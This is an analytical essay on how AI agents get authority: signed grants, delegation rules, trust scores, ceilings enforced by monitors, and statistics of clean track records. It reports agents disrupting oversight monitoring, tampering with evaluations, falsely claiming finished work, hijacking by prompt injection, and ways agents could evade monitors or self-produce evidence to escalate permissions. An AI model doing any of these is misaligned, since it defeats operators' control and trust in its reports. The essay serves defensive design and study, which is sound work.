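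Nelson's draft makes the agent responsible for running these checks. The checks offer protection only if ordinary code outside the model runs them, because an attacker who controlled the model could make it skip them. South and colleagues avoid this problem by having the service that receives the request verify the token.

If the agent needs to do something the receipt doesn't cover, it can ask the engineer for another receipt for that one action. Its past conduct doesn't remove the need to ask. The permission ends at 15:00, and even after 39 successful releases, the agent will need a new receipt for the next one, just as it did for the first.

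The agent may want to pass some of the work to a second agent, for instance to run tests after the release. *Attenuation* is the rule that it can pass on no more authority than it has. If *A* is the set of actions a receipt allows, *D* the set it forbids and *T* its time window, Nelson's version of the rule requires:

*A*(second agent) ⊂ *A*(first agent)

*D*(second agent) ⊇ *D*(first agent)

*T*(second agent) ⊆ *T*(first agent)

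The first condition requires the second agent to receive fewer permissions than the first one has. Bucci's looser rule lets an agent pass on everything it holds but nothing more. Bucci also warns that a complete ban on delegation leads to shared credentials. Nelson's rule could cause a milder version of that problem. An agent with permission for exactly one action could never delegate that action, so its operator might request a broader receipt than the job needs so that the agent has a permission to leave out when it delegates.

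### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody with the engineer's private key approved these exact terms and that nobody has altered them since. The log's timestamp shows when the grant was registered. Most companies today have less evidence of what a user agreed to, perhaps only a chat message or a ticked box. But the signature doesn't prove that the engineer understood the terms or was the one using the key, and it isn't evidence that the deployment is a good idea.

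Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, identify two further gaps that better cryptography of the same kind wouldn't close. They define a proof that links a particular agent, request and context and shows that the request satisfies a policy. They have built a prototype of part of it. Even a perfect proof of this kind reveals nothing about why the agent made the request. It also doesn't guarantee that the system then carries out the request it checked:

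proof accepted ⇏ request executed = request authorised

The proof concerns a description of the action, and the software that produces it can't detect what happens afterwards. Showing that the action matched its description requires evidence from the moment of execution, such as evidence from secure hardware. Bucci describes a real system that signed the permissions and the request separately. An attacker attached a different request to a valid set of permissions, and the fix was to use one signature for both.

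Time creates another gap. Bucci's draft rests on four axioms:

- Knowing who is acting is necessary but doesn't establish that they have authority.
- A permission that nothing enforces is only advice.
- The system has to evaluate authority when the agent acts, and not only when somebody issues the grant.
- Authority depends on the current state of the person, the agent and the conditions behind the grant.

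The last two mean that a grant may stop being current before it expires. Suppose the engineer cancels the release at 14:35 because a customer has objected, but forgets to revoke the receipt. Every check would still pass. Bucci calls this "ghost execution" and wants systems to track whether the purpose of a grant still holds, which existing standards don't do.

The fourth axiom also makes the agent's behaviour relevant again, because if authority depends on the agent's current state, a sign of malfunction should count against it. Nelson accepts this and adds a trust score that starts at 100 in each session, falls when software detects an anomaly and rises by 0.01 with each clean action. The session stops if the score drops below 10. A high score can't add anything to the receipt, and no record carries over to the next session.

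With Nelson's default values, each detected prompt injection lowers the score by only 0.8 points, so it would take 113 of them to suspend a session under this rule, although a separate risk check can stop individual actions much sooner. These numbers matter less than the principle that a scheme based on grants can let bad behaviour reduce what an agent may do without letting good behaviour increase it.

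### Reliability and consent

The most basic argument for grant-only authority is that doing a job well doesn't give anyone the right to do it. Bucci and Lu observe in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, another early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, that a system can perform a task accurately while acting outside its authority. They hold that automated systems create no authority of their own and can only use what a person or organisation with the relevant right has given them.

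The coding agent's 500 sessions are evidence that its next change will work, but not that the company wants the change to go live the night before a holiday, or that the company's contract with a customer allows automated releases. *Why Authorization Is the Hard Problem in Agentic AI* (2026) makes a related distinction between standing authority, which depends on who is acting, and delegated authority, which depends on why they are acting. Organisations can give people standing authority because they trust them to judge when to use it. An agent needs permission for a specific purpose, and that permission should expire when the purpose ends.

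Supporters of earned authority can answer that a principal may consent to a rule. An operator who adopts AWS's scheme has agreed that any agent scoring above 90 gets full access, and could sign that rule with a private key, so the agent's authority would rest on consent. Supporters of grant-only authority can reply that the operator agreed to the rule without knowing which agent would satisfy it, or in what circumstances. That difference is real, but an ordinary grant also covers actions that nobody foresaw. The argument from consent therefore shows that a record can't create authority by itself, which few people dispute, but it doesn't settle how specific the consent has to be.

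### Audit and withdrawal

A grant also makes it easier to find out why an agent could act. After a bad release, an investigator can look up who permitted it, on what terms and until when. Under a scoring scheme, the investigator must reconstruct the agent's score at the time and then find out who chose the weights and thresholds. Sato's signed log would make this possible, so the advantage of grants for auditing is mostly that they take less work.

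Grants have a clearer advantage when the operator changes its mind. The operator can revoke a grant without alleging that the agent did anything wrong, much as agency law generally lets a principal end an agent's authority at will. If authority depended on a score earned over 500 clean sessions, the operator could not revoke those sessions. It would have to override the score, which would remain an argument for restoring the agent's authority.

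Revocation works only if the checker learns of it in time. Nelson recommends that real-time systems check for revocations every 60 seconds. An offline checker will accept a revoked receipt unless the receipt requires an online check.

### Compromised agents

When an attacker takes over an agent, its behaviour changes before its record does. If instructions planted in a web page hijack a coding agent in its 501st session, the agent's record still consists of 500 clean sessions. Earned authority also gives the widest access to the agents with the best records, which makes them the most attractive targets.

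*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system that gives agents no standing authority for high-stakes changes. It assumes that an attacker may already control the agent. When the agent proposes a change, software assembles a file containing the proposed action, the circumstances, the relevant policies, a risk assessment and the most that an approval could permit. Several independent evaluators examine the same file. If they approve, the system issues a temporary identity that can do only what the file allows. For example, an agent that wanted to shut down a cloud server could shut down only that server, within a set period, and perhaps only after rechecking the server's traffic.

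But a compromised agent keeps its grant as well as its record. In the release example, an attacker could use one permission for half an hour, and the damage is limited only because the engineer made the grant narrow and short. A grant to deploy anything for a year would offer almost no protection, however many signatures it carried. A scheme that based authority on past reliability would limit the damage just as well if its permissions were equally limited. The risk of compromise is therefore an argument against track records only when operators use them to make authority broader or longer-lasting, though that is usually why operators consult them.

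### Inferred permission

Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of refusing by default implies that an agent has no permission unless someone has granted it. In October 2026 OpenAI reported two internal coding tasks in which agents disrupted the monitoring of their behaviour, and in one of them the agent had too broadly interpreted an instruction against sending Slack messages, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026). Supporters of grant-only authority can see a similar mistake in promotion by score, where the operator's software treats an agent's history as permission that nobody gave.

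Relying only on a current grant is difficult because every instruction leaves something out. Somebody who asks an agent to fix a broken website probably wants it to restart the server if necessary. An agent that inferred nothing would have to ask for permission constantly, which leads to approval fatigue. South and colleagues accept that people will give instructions in ordinary language. They propose that a model translate the instructions into precise rules, which the user corrects and approves before they take effect. They admit that users may miss errors in the translation, especially when the rules are long.

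Nelson starts from the agent's behaviour instead. The agent attempts the task in a sandbox with simulated email, files and payments, while software records every operation it tries. The software then drafts a scope from this record, flags risky operations and summarises the result in plain language. The user edits the draft and signs it. This is a sensible use of past behaviour because the trial shows what the task requires, and a person still decides whether to allow it.

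However, Nelson also offers a "guided mode" for operators who trust what they have observed. It runs the whole process, including approval, in one step and doesn't require a person to look at the result. An agent's past behaviour then determines its authority without anyone deciding that it should, which the protocol's signatures are meant to prevent.

The same question applies to He and Yu's scheme, in which most evaluators can be programs that apply policies or simulate effects, with people involved in elevated or exceptional cases. Approval is explicit and fully recorded, but for many actions no person gives it. If a program may grant permission after judging the evidence, supporters of grant-only authority need to explain why it may consider a server's state but not the agent's history.

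### Experts and bosses

The argument from consent has a parallel in political philosophy. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund describes an "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of concluding that some people should have power over others because they know better. His answer to a would-be expert ruler is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund grants that some people would govern better than others, but he argues that political authority needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are.

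Joseph Raz gives competence a larger role in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argues that the normal way to justify an authority is to show that people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. A patient who wants to recover, and will do so sooner by following a doctor's orders, has a reason to treat the orders as binding. Expertise can therefore be part of what gives someone authority. Raz doesn't think it always does, because on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well.

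Both philosophers are concerned with rule over people, who then have a duty to obey. The coding agent doesn't rule anyone, but carries out a task for a company that could do the work itself or give it to someone else. This difference makes Estlund's distinction easier to accept, since hardly anyone thinks a skilled locksmith may open a stranger's door uninvited. It also means that Raz's view can support only a reason to issue a grant. If the company would do better by leaving deployments to the agent, it has a good reason to authorize them, but the agent has no authority to deploy until the company does so.

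The parallel is closer when an agent makes decisions about people who never hired it, such as whether a claimant receives a payment. The legitimacy of its authority then depends partly on how well it serves those people, as Raz would expect. A valid signature from the company that runs the agent doesn't show how well it serves them.

### Screened officers and release codes

Nuclear weapons procedures are a practical precedent for separating reliability from authority. Saltzer and Schroeder mention them as an example of a two-key system, in which a weapon fires only if two people both give the correct command. The United States also screens the people who do this work through its Personnel Reliability Program, which examines their health, conduct and past performance before they start. Supervisors continue to watch them and can remove them from duty immediately.

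Passing the screening qualifies an officer for the post, but using a weapon still requires an authenticated order. Many weapons also have a coded lock, and even an officer with twenty spotless years can't arm them without a code from higher command. The screening is still necessary because nobody wants an unstable person at the controls when a valid order arrives.

This arrangement supports the claim that even an excellent record shouldn't be enough to unlock a dangerous power. The record still matters, because a bad one is enough to remove an officer. Launch duty is also unusual work, because officers can't build up a record of successful launches, which would be the directly relevant performance to reward, and a single unauthorised launch could be catastrophic.

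Even with nuclear weapons, governments have relaxed the rule when waiting for a code seemed too risky. For most of the Cold War, American missile submarines had no code locks, partly because an attack might have cut a crew off from anyone who could send the code. The navy relied instead on procedure, the need for several people to act together, and the crew's reliability. A company that deploys software forty times a day has a different reason to relax the rule, since a bad release does far less harm than a missile launch and the rule requires someone to approve every release.

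## The case for earned authority under a fixed ceiling

A company that deploys software forty times a day could sign one broader grant and let its agent's record determine how much of that grant is in force at any moment. It may prefer this to signing forty grants or letting a score decide what the agent can do. Zhang and Zhang give the fullest account of how such a grant would work.

The case for earned authority starts from the fact that the authority a task requires can change while the agent is doing it. Suppose a coding agent runs tests on its own machine, and an update replaces the test program with one that also sends results to a remote server. The agent now needs network access for a job that didn't require it before, and a later update could remove the need. Any fixed set of permissions will be too small for part of the work or too large for the rest. But letting authority follow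 the agent's apparent needs would be dangerous, because those depend on its memory, instructions and plans, and an attacker who has changed these can make the agent appear to need anything.

### The ceiling rule

In Zhang and Zhang's model, a grant fixes a *ceiling*, the full set of effects the agent may ever have under that grant, and the permissions within it that are active at the start. An effect is a type of action paired with its target, such as changing a file in one repository. The grant can also limit the agent to one stage of a task or a number of actions, and it lists the changes to the agent that don't suspend the grant.

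As the work goes on, the system around the agent proposes new sets of permissions. A monitor, which is a program outside the agent that checks its actions, applies one rule to each proposal:

active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ means that the agent gets only the permissions in both sets. If the ceiling allows editing, testing and merging, and the system proposes editing, merging and deploying, the agent may edit and merge. It can't deploy because the ceiling doesn't include deployment, and it can't run tests because the proposal doesn't include testing.

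A proposal that only reduces authority always takes effect. A proposal to increase it must first meet an evidence condition in the grant, such as a run of passing tests. The same applies to a proposal that exchanges one permission for another, since the agent would gain a permission it didn't have. Only a new grant from the user can change the ceiling.

*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a system that uses an agent's record to reduce its authority. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8. An anomaly multiplies the score by 0.7, while a normal result closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. After two anomalies in a row the score is 0.392 and the agent loses permission to write. After three it is 0.274, and the system revokes all the agent's permissions and confines it to a sandbox. Recovering to 0.8 after a single anomaly would take 79 normal results. The system counts refused requests as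 anomalies, so an agent that asks three times for something harmless but forbidden ends up in the sandbox. Across 23 combinations of settings, it took between 1 and 10 anomalies for an agent to be sandboxed.

The ceiling rule allows reductions but doesn't require them. Zhang and Zhang point out that evidence from earlier in a session doesn't disappear, so an agent's active authority will tend to rise to the ceiling and stay there. They suggest removing any permission the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps. The operator still has to choose a rule that works, and the one Shihab and colleagues simulated never lowered an agent's level when its readiness declined slowly.

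### Why effects stay under the ceiling

Zhang and Zhang prove that, under certain assumptions, nothing the agent does can go beyond the ceiling. The proof follows a single action:

1. The agent requests an action, and the monitor works out which effects the request could have.
2. The monitor allows the action only if all of those effects are within the active authority.
3. The active authority is within the ceiling, because the rule removes everything else.
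4. The action has no effects beyond the ones the monitor identified.

With ⊆ meaning "is contained in", this gives:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active authority ⊆ ceiling

The same reasoning applies to every action the agent takes under the grant. If the agent passes work to a second agent, attenuation keeps the second agent's authority within the first agent's, and so under the same ceiling.

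This proof does not depend on the agent's record. Even an agent that had forged all its evidence could raise its active authority only as far as the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang conclude that operators can use fairly weak evidence to adjust authority below the ceiling. A test pass rate, for example, may help an operator avoid giving a clumsy agent more authority than it can handle, even though it won't keep an attacker out.

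The full version of the proof makes six assumptions:

- Every action with a protected effect goes through the monitor. An agent that finds a server password in a file could bypass it.
- The agent can't alter the monitor, its list of grants or its log. If the permission settings were in the repository that the coding agent edits, the agent could raise its own ceiling.
- The monitor never underestimates what an action could do. It may overestimate, which blocks some harmless actions.
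- The monitor applies its rules correctly.
- Each action relies on a single grant, so the agent can't combine two narrow grants to do something that neither allows.
- Delegation never widens authority, and the chain of delegation has an end.

The rule constrains the agent only if the monitor checks every action and the agent can't tamper with the monitor. The monitor must also know what each action could do, which is probably the hardest condition to meet in practice. Zhang and Zhang describe a coding agent that may run tests but has no network tools. Its harness then loads a networking service without notifying the monitor, and the test program starts sending its output to an outside server. The agent asks only to run the tests, so the monitor allows it, and data leaves the company. The monitor has applied its rules correctly to out-of-date information, and it will make the same mistake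 every time the tests run.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, prove a similar result that allows for an imperfect monitor. In their version, the probability that an agent exceeds its ceiling at any point during *n* checks is at most:

δ_A(*n*) + δ_impl + δ_hash

Here δ_A(*n*) is the probability that the monitor underestimates the effects of at least one action, δ_impl covers software flaws that let the agent get around the monitor, and δ_hash covers someone swapping the ceiling for another with the same cryptographic fingerprint. The bound depends on the number of attempts but not on what the agent has learned. If a monitor wrongly allowed one forbidden request in 100,000, an agent that made 10,000 such requests would have about a 10% chance of getting at least one through.

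Unlike Zhang and Zhang, Qin and colleagues ran experiments. They attacked several monitors with 32 disguised actions. A monitor that looked for forbidden names and stated intentions let 75% through, while one that followed each action's effects as it ran let none through. In separate tests, agents under pressure to score well tried to tamper with their own evaluation, and the monitor blocked every forbidden effect. The results are encouraging, but an attacker isn't limited to those 32 actions. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't solved the general problem of predicting what an arbitrary command will do.

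An agent can also do harm without exceeding its ceiling. An agent that may read customer files and send email can email a customer's file to a stranger, because each effect is permitted on its own. Zhang and Zhang say that their proof doesn't cover this case. Qin and colleagues treat moving secret data to the network as a separate effect that needs its own permission. Neither proof shows that an action is a good idea, and an agent can put a broken release on a server it may use while staying under the ceiling.

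### Evidence the agent can produce itself

An agent's active authority is often much smaller than its ceiling. Zhang and Zhang show that whether it gives a tighter guarantee than the ceiling does depends on where the evidence for increasing it comes from.

Suppose the coding agent may run tests, and enough passing tests earn it permission to merge changes. A run of clean merges then earns it permission to deploy. The agent can meet each condition using the authority it already has, so an attacker who controls it can raise it to the ceiling. The ceiling is therefore the only guaranteed limit, whatever the agent's current level. This grant protects against an attacker no better than giving the agent everything under the ceiling on the first day.

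A badly behaved agent can produce the same good record as a well-behaved one. It could fake the record by writing tests that always pass, but it could also do excellent work until it has the permission it wants. AWS's running score has this weakness, because a new agent can behave well for as many actions as promotion requires. Against an attacker, the scheme therefore can't guarantee any limit below full access, even while the agent is on probation.

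An agent's own results can be poor evidence of its reliability even when nobody is attacking it. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the results of five agent configurations on 108 benchmark tasks. All five had passed some tasks without any traceable computation behind the answer and had falsely claimed to have completed work. Across five runs of each task, between 18% and 46% of the tasks, depending on the configuration, had scores in more than one band. An operator who promoted an agent after one good run could easily have decided against it after another.

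The guarantee is stronger when some permissions require evidence that the agent can't produce itself. Suppose an agent can earn permission to merge code by passing tests, but can deploy it only after an engineer has also signed. Because the agent can't produce the signature, the guarantee excludes deployment until an engineer signs, even though deployment is under the ceiling. Requiring an independent audit, or a test that the agent can't run on itself, has the same effect. Zhang and Zhang also allow a waiting period, but this protects least because time passes whether or not anyone examines the agent.

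The outside condition has to cover every route to the dangerous permission. At some companies, merging a change into the main code automatically deploys it, so an agent that can merge could deploy without a signature if only the deployment command required one. Removing unused permissions doesn't improve the guarantee, because the agent can earn them back in the same way.

Self-produced evidence is still useful against ordinary mistakes. An agent that keeps failing its tests won't get permission to merge, which should reduce the harm it does on average. But Zhang and Zhang argue that an operator shouldn't count such evidence as protection against a hijacked agent.

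### The coding agent under two ceilings

Suppose the company with the coding agent puts production deployment above the ceiling. The agent may edit, test and propose changes, and the grant allows it to merge them if its record is good enough. After 500 clean sessions, the system proposes letting the agent merge and deploy. The monitor applies the rule and adds only the permission to merge. Another 5,000 clean sessions would not let the agent deploy. If the company wants that, somebody has to issue a new grant, as supporters of grant-only authority would require.

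The company could instead put deployment below the ceiling but keep it inactive until the agent meets the evidence condition. The agent still couldn't deploy on its first day, but the company's protection would depend on that condition.

| Position of deployment | Can the agent deploy on the first day? | Could a hijacked agent gain permission to deploy by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Above the ceiling | No | No |
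| Below it, active after enough passing tests | No | Yes |
| Below it, active after an engineer signs | No | No |

The most relevant evidence would be a record of safe deployments, but the agent can't build one while it isn't allowed to deploy. Zhang and Zhang make the same point about any tool an agent has never been able to use. The company therefore has to rely on evidence from other work, such as the 500 editing sessions, or let the agent practise. The grant could allow deployments that an engineer confirms one at a time, and require a further signature before the agent deploys alone. The agent would then have a relevant record by the time somebody has to decide whether to sign, although that record would again partly reflect the engineer's judgment.

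### Authority that follows current evidence

Zhang and Zhang leave the question of which evidence counts to the terms of the grant. Shajari proposes a way to decide this while the agent is running. Evidence is *valid* if it is authentic and hasn't expired, and *applicable* if current conditions match those under which it was gathered. A successful evaluation of a trading agent in calm markets is still valid after a crash, but it is no longer applicable. Likewise, the coding agent's 500 sessions are valid evidence about editing, but it is doubtful that they apply to deployment.

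Shajari's system uses only valid and applicable evidence to support specific claims, for instance that the agent's trading strategy is sound. A policy determines how much authority those claims justify, up to a ceiling the principal has declared. When conditions change, the system identifies which evidence depended on the old conditions, reassesses the claims and recalculates the agent's authority.

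An agent's authority may change after the system approves an action but before the agent carries it out. In Shajari's example, the system approves an order under version 41 of a trading agent's authority and places it in a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, creating version 42. Software that relied on the earlier approval would still send the order. In Shajari's design, a checkpoint compares the two version numbers and refuses the order, which can go ahead only after a complete new approval under version 42. The number increases whenever the agent's authority changes, including when it shrinks. Since one number covers all of an agent's permissions, a change to any of them also cancels unrelated pending actions.

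Shajari built a prototype on an open-source trading program with a simulated broker and ran 48 tests of the trading setup. In one scenario, the ceiling was $30,000 per order and the policy allowed $10,000 in normal markets. When the test switched to unfamiliar market conditions, the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent could no longer trade live, only propose simulated orders for a human to approve. It regained its earlier authority when the market returned to normal. The agent was the same throughout. Under a more tolerant policy, the same evidence led to a limit of $5,000 and the agent could continue trading live. Changing the colour theme of a dashboard had no effect on authority, as intended. When the agent presented an approval from version 1 of its authority after version 2 had taken effect, the system refused it without contacting the broker.

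The tests show that the prototype follows its rules, but they give little evidence of how it would perform in a real market. Shajari designed both the system and the scenarios, and the tests supplied each change directly, so they don't measure how quickly the system would detect one. Until the system detects a change, the version number stays the same and old approvals continue to work. The checkpoint also can't recall an order that a real broker has already accepted. Shajari acknowledges these limits and discloses two pending patent applications in the area.

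The agent in the tests only lost authority and regained it. No test had an agent earn more than it started with, which is the most important gap for the dispute over earned authority. Shajari does describe how a trading agent might earn more authority, progressing from simulated trades to small real ones on evidence from protected logs, hidden tests or human reviewers. The agent's conduct would provide some of the evidence, but the agent wouldn't judge whether it was sufficient. Success in simulation would carry limited weight, since it can't show how the agent copes with scarce buyers or irreversible losses.

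Shajari warns that if an agent's authority is reduced quickly, an attacker who can trigger false alarms could keep it low and cancel the agent's pending work. An operator could require a second source before acting on an ambiguous warning, but that would delay the response to a real one.

### Who sets the ceiling

Someone still has to choose the ceiling, and Zhang and Zhang offer no general method. If it is too high, the guarantee excludes very little, and if it is too low, the agent keeps stopping to ask for a new grant.

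Others suggest basing the choice on the consequences of a mistake. In *Earned, Not Configured*, the practitioner shyanming sorts actions by how hard they are to undo and holds that some are too severe to delegate however clean the record looks. Under this scheme, circumstances can make an action count as riskier but never as safer. For example, clearing a cache is easy to reverse on a quiet afternoon but may make things worse during an outage. *Separating Capability from Permission* describes a data-engineering agent whose organisation deliberately allowed it less autonomy than its capability rating would support, because of the risks, how reversible its actions were and how ready the organisation was. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, would require approval for sensitive actions at every level of trust and prevent agents from editing their own trust level. They haven't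 tested this design.

Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, proposes recording the decisions in a table with one row for each kind of work. Each row covers how independently the agent may act, who answers for it, where a person can intervene, what harm remains possible, and what would reopen the decision, including an expiry date. An agent that removes phishing emails can safely read every mailbox, but a wrong deletion could permanently destroy a legitimate message, so its owner would set separate limits for reading and deleting. Zeltser cites a 2026 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, in which 39% of organisations described their use of generative AI for security work as informal, with no policy. In those organisations, the first ceiling may be whatever access the agent already has.

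Nobody knows how well a ceiling would work alongside an evidence condition. Zhang and Zhang report no measurements, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown which signals predict safe behaviour below a ceiling. A useful experiment would run the same agents under the same ceiling, with and without an evidence condition, and compare harmful actions and interruptions. If the condition made little difference, an operator might as well activate the whole grant from the start.

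A deeper objection is that people will raise the ceiling because of the record. Zeltser expects security teams to widen an agent's autonomy as it earns trust. When the coding agent's grant expires, a manager who has seen 500 clean sessions will be more willing to include deployment in the next grant than one who has seen five. The dispute between earned and grant-only authority then becomes a dispute about whether the record should influence the next grant. The result could closely resemble Sato's draft, where software prepares the case for promotion and a person signs it.

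Zhang and Zhang's full theorem limits an agent to the effects allowed by all the ceilings a user has issued, taken together, so each higher ceiling widens the limit. If a clean record reliably persuades the user to sign a higher ceiling, the long-run limit is the highest ceiling the agent can obtain with its record. A signature counts as outside evidence only if the person might refuse to sign. If a manager approves every increase after a good month, the agent can earn the signature by itself, and shyanming warns that a clean month can lead people to delegate things they never should.

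Even so, a fixed ceiling is safer than automatic promotion. An attacker who controls the agent can't get past the ceiling until a person decides to raise it, and that person can consider more than the record, including whether the company wants an agent doing this work at all. These decisions can also be rare. A company that reviews its ceiling every quarter makes four a year, whereas one that approves forty releases every working day makes about 10,000. With only four, the company can have a named person make each decision and write down the reason, as shyanming recommends, while still letting anyone lower the ceiling immediately in an emergency. The person who signs will still have to judge how much weight to give a clean record.

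## How much a clean record can prove

Before approving a higher limit for the coding agent, a manager can calculate the most that its 500 clean sessions could prove. Engineers have long used the same calculation to decide how much testing a safety-critical system needs.

### The limit set by a run without failures

Suppose each session has the same probability *p* of ending in a harmful error, and the outcome of one session doesn't affect any other. The probability that *n* sessions in a row all go well is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. An agent with a high failure rate would rarely produce a long clean run, so the run is evidence against high rates. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the one for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives:

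*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is above 30

After 500 clean sessions, the upper limit on the rate of harmful errors is about 0.6%, or one in every 167 sessions. After 20 clean sessions, the minimum Sato requires for each score, it is about 14%. To show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 sessions, a company would need about 30,000 clean ones, which would take eight years at ten sessions a day.

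Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, apply this bound to the common rule that an agent may act alone after ten clean approvals. An agent with that record could still have a failure rate as high as 25.9%. Taneja and Weber, whose company Pheo makes software that controls agents' actions, propose that each operator state the risk it can tolerate and derive the number of approvals from that. By this standard, ten approvals are too few by a factor of 3 to 15. Their system also sorts actions into 33 types, 13 of which always need approval, however good the agent's record.

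A record that includes a failure can still prove reliability, but it takes more trials. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), showing with 90% confidence that a simulated robot fails less than 5% of the time takes 45 trials if none fails, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail. If the coding agent deleted a colleague's work in session 501, the upper limit on its failure rate would rise from 0.6% to about 0.9%.

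The 5% convention matters most when a company chooses among many agents. If 100 agents each failed in 0.6% of their sessions, about five would still complete 500 sessions without an error. A company that promoted those five would be rewarding luck, because they would be no more reliable than the other 95.

### From a failure rate to a decision

Whether 0.6% is low enough depends on what a failure costs. If an error causes a loss *L* and reviewing an action costs *c*, an operator who wants the lowest expected cost should skip the review when:

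*p* × *L* < *c*

With a failure rate of 0.6% and a $2 review, autonomy makes sense only where a failure costs less than about $335.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate left | Largest loss at which skipping a $2 review pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | $8 |
| 20 | 13.9% | $14 |
| 50 | 5.8% | $34 |
| 500 | 0.6% | $335 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $20,000 |

If a customer-service agent has issued 500 refunds without a mistake, and the system blocks any refund above $50, then at the 0.6% limit on its error rate an unreviewed refund has an expected loss of at most 30 cents. A $2 check would cost more than it saves. This result depends on the $50 block. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation in simulated customer service for every model tested. The operator should therefore use the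 largest refund the system allows as *L*, not the typical one.

Suppose an agent has made 500 clean releases and a bad one would cost $100,000. The expected loss is up to $600 per release, so it is worth paying an engineer $100 to spend an hour reviewing each one. Skipping that review would require evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 clean releases. But the company can also reduce *L*. If it sent each release to 1% of customers first and withdrew it automatically when something broke, a failure might cost $1,000. The expected loss would then be up to $6 per release, and 500 clean releases would be enough to justify skipping the review.

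Using the upper limit as the failure rate is cautious. If the operator instead treats every failure rate as equally likely before the first session, the expected rate after *n* clean sessions is 1/(*n* + 2), or about 0.2% for 500. The $335 threshold then rises to about $1,000. The refund and the full release stay on the same sides of the threshold, but in a borderline case the operator has to decide how cautious to be.

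The simple rule also assumes that reviewers catch everything. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) corrects for this by adding the errors that remain after review. If *r* is the probability that a reviewed action is still wrong, review pays only when:

*p* > *r* + *c*/*L*

The threshold for a $2 review rises from $335 to about $500 if reviewers miss a third of the errors, and review is never worth its cost if they miss all of them.

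An agent that builds on its own unreviewed mistake can turn one error into several, so the expected harm per action grows with the share of actions nobody checks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this in its cost formula. In its worked example, if the basic harm from an unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of review, the total cost is lowest when 78% of actions go unreviewed. If the harm is 80% of the cost of review, that share falls to 8%. The simple rule would leave all actions unreviewed in both cases.

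A small risk per action can also add up. Over 10,000 releases a year, a failure rate of 0.6% would mean 60 bad ones. On a day with 40 releases, the chance of at least one failure would be about 21%.

### When 500 sessions count as fewer

The bound assumes that every session is a fresh test. Suppose all 500 sessions took place between February and November, and the agent has a fault that appears only when the year changes. The fault would be absent from the record but could affect every session on 1 January.

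Even a small correlation between sessions' outcomes can greatly reduce what a clean record proves. As a rough guide, *n* sessions whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ carry as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, 500 sessions count as about 83, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.6% to about 3.5%.

An operator rarely knows how correlated the tests are. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that after many clean tests, assuming independence can give the most optimistic answer that an assessor's beliefs allow. Further clean tests can eventually reduce confidence. An extremely long clean run is unlikely for a system with even a small failure rate, so at some point it becomes more plausible that the tests are repeating one another. According to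 *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), this doesn't happen if the system may have no faults, because a faultless system would also produce an endless clean run.

A related problem arises when an agent can repeatedly attempt something dangerous. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider tests in which an agent tries each step of a harmful task separately and fails every time. Suppose the agent has failed each of four steps ten times, and the evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. The record supports that claim for at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. An agent that saves its work to files between sessions is closer to the second case.

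Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in deployment than in the tests, whatever has happened before, and the tests can't check this. The assumption can fail when several steps succeed for the same reason. Suppose each step succeeds only if the agent has found an administrator's password, and there is a 1% chance that it has. Treating two steps as independent would give a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing both, but the true chance is 1 in 100.

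Copies of one model are likely to share faults. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents running on the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, so ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Using a different supplier may not help much, since *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 when it compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Forecasting probably exaggerates the problem, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong at once. The correlations may be lower for coding, but an operator who runs ten copies for 50 sessions each shouldn't treat these as 500 independent trials.

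Easy cases can also make up most of a log. If 450 of the coding agent's sessions fixed typing errors and 50 changed the database, the upper bound on its failure rate for database changes is 5.8%, not 0.6%. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for safety-related machine learning, estimates a separate failure probability for each kind of situation. Separate estimates are less misleading but require more data, because 500 sessions divided evenly among ten kinds of work leave only 50 of each. The sample also has to match the work the agent will do alone. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) therefore has experts evaluate the answers that a proposed rule would release, since a good average across all answers could hide errors in the released ones.

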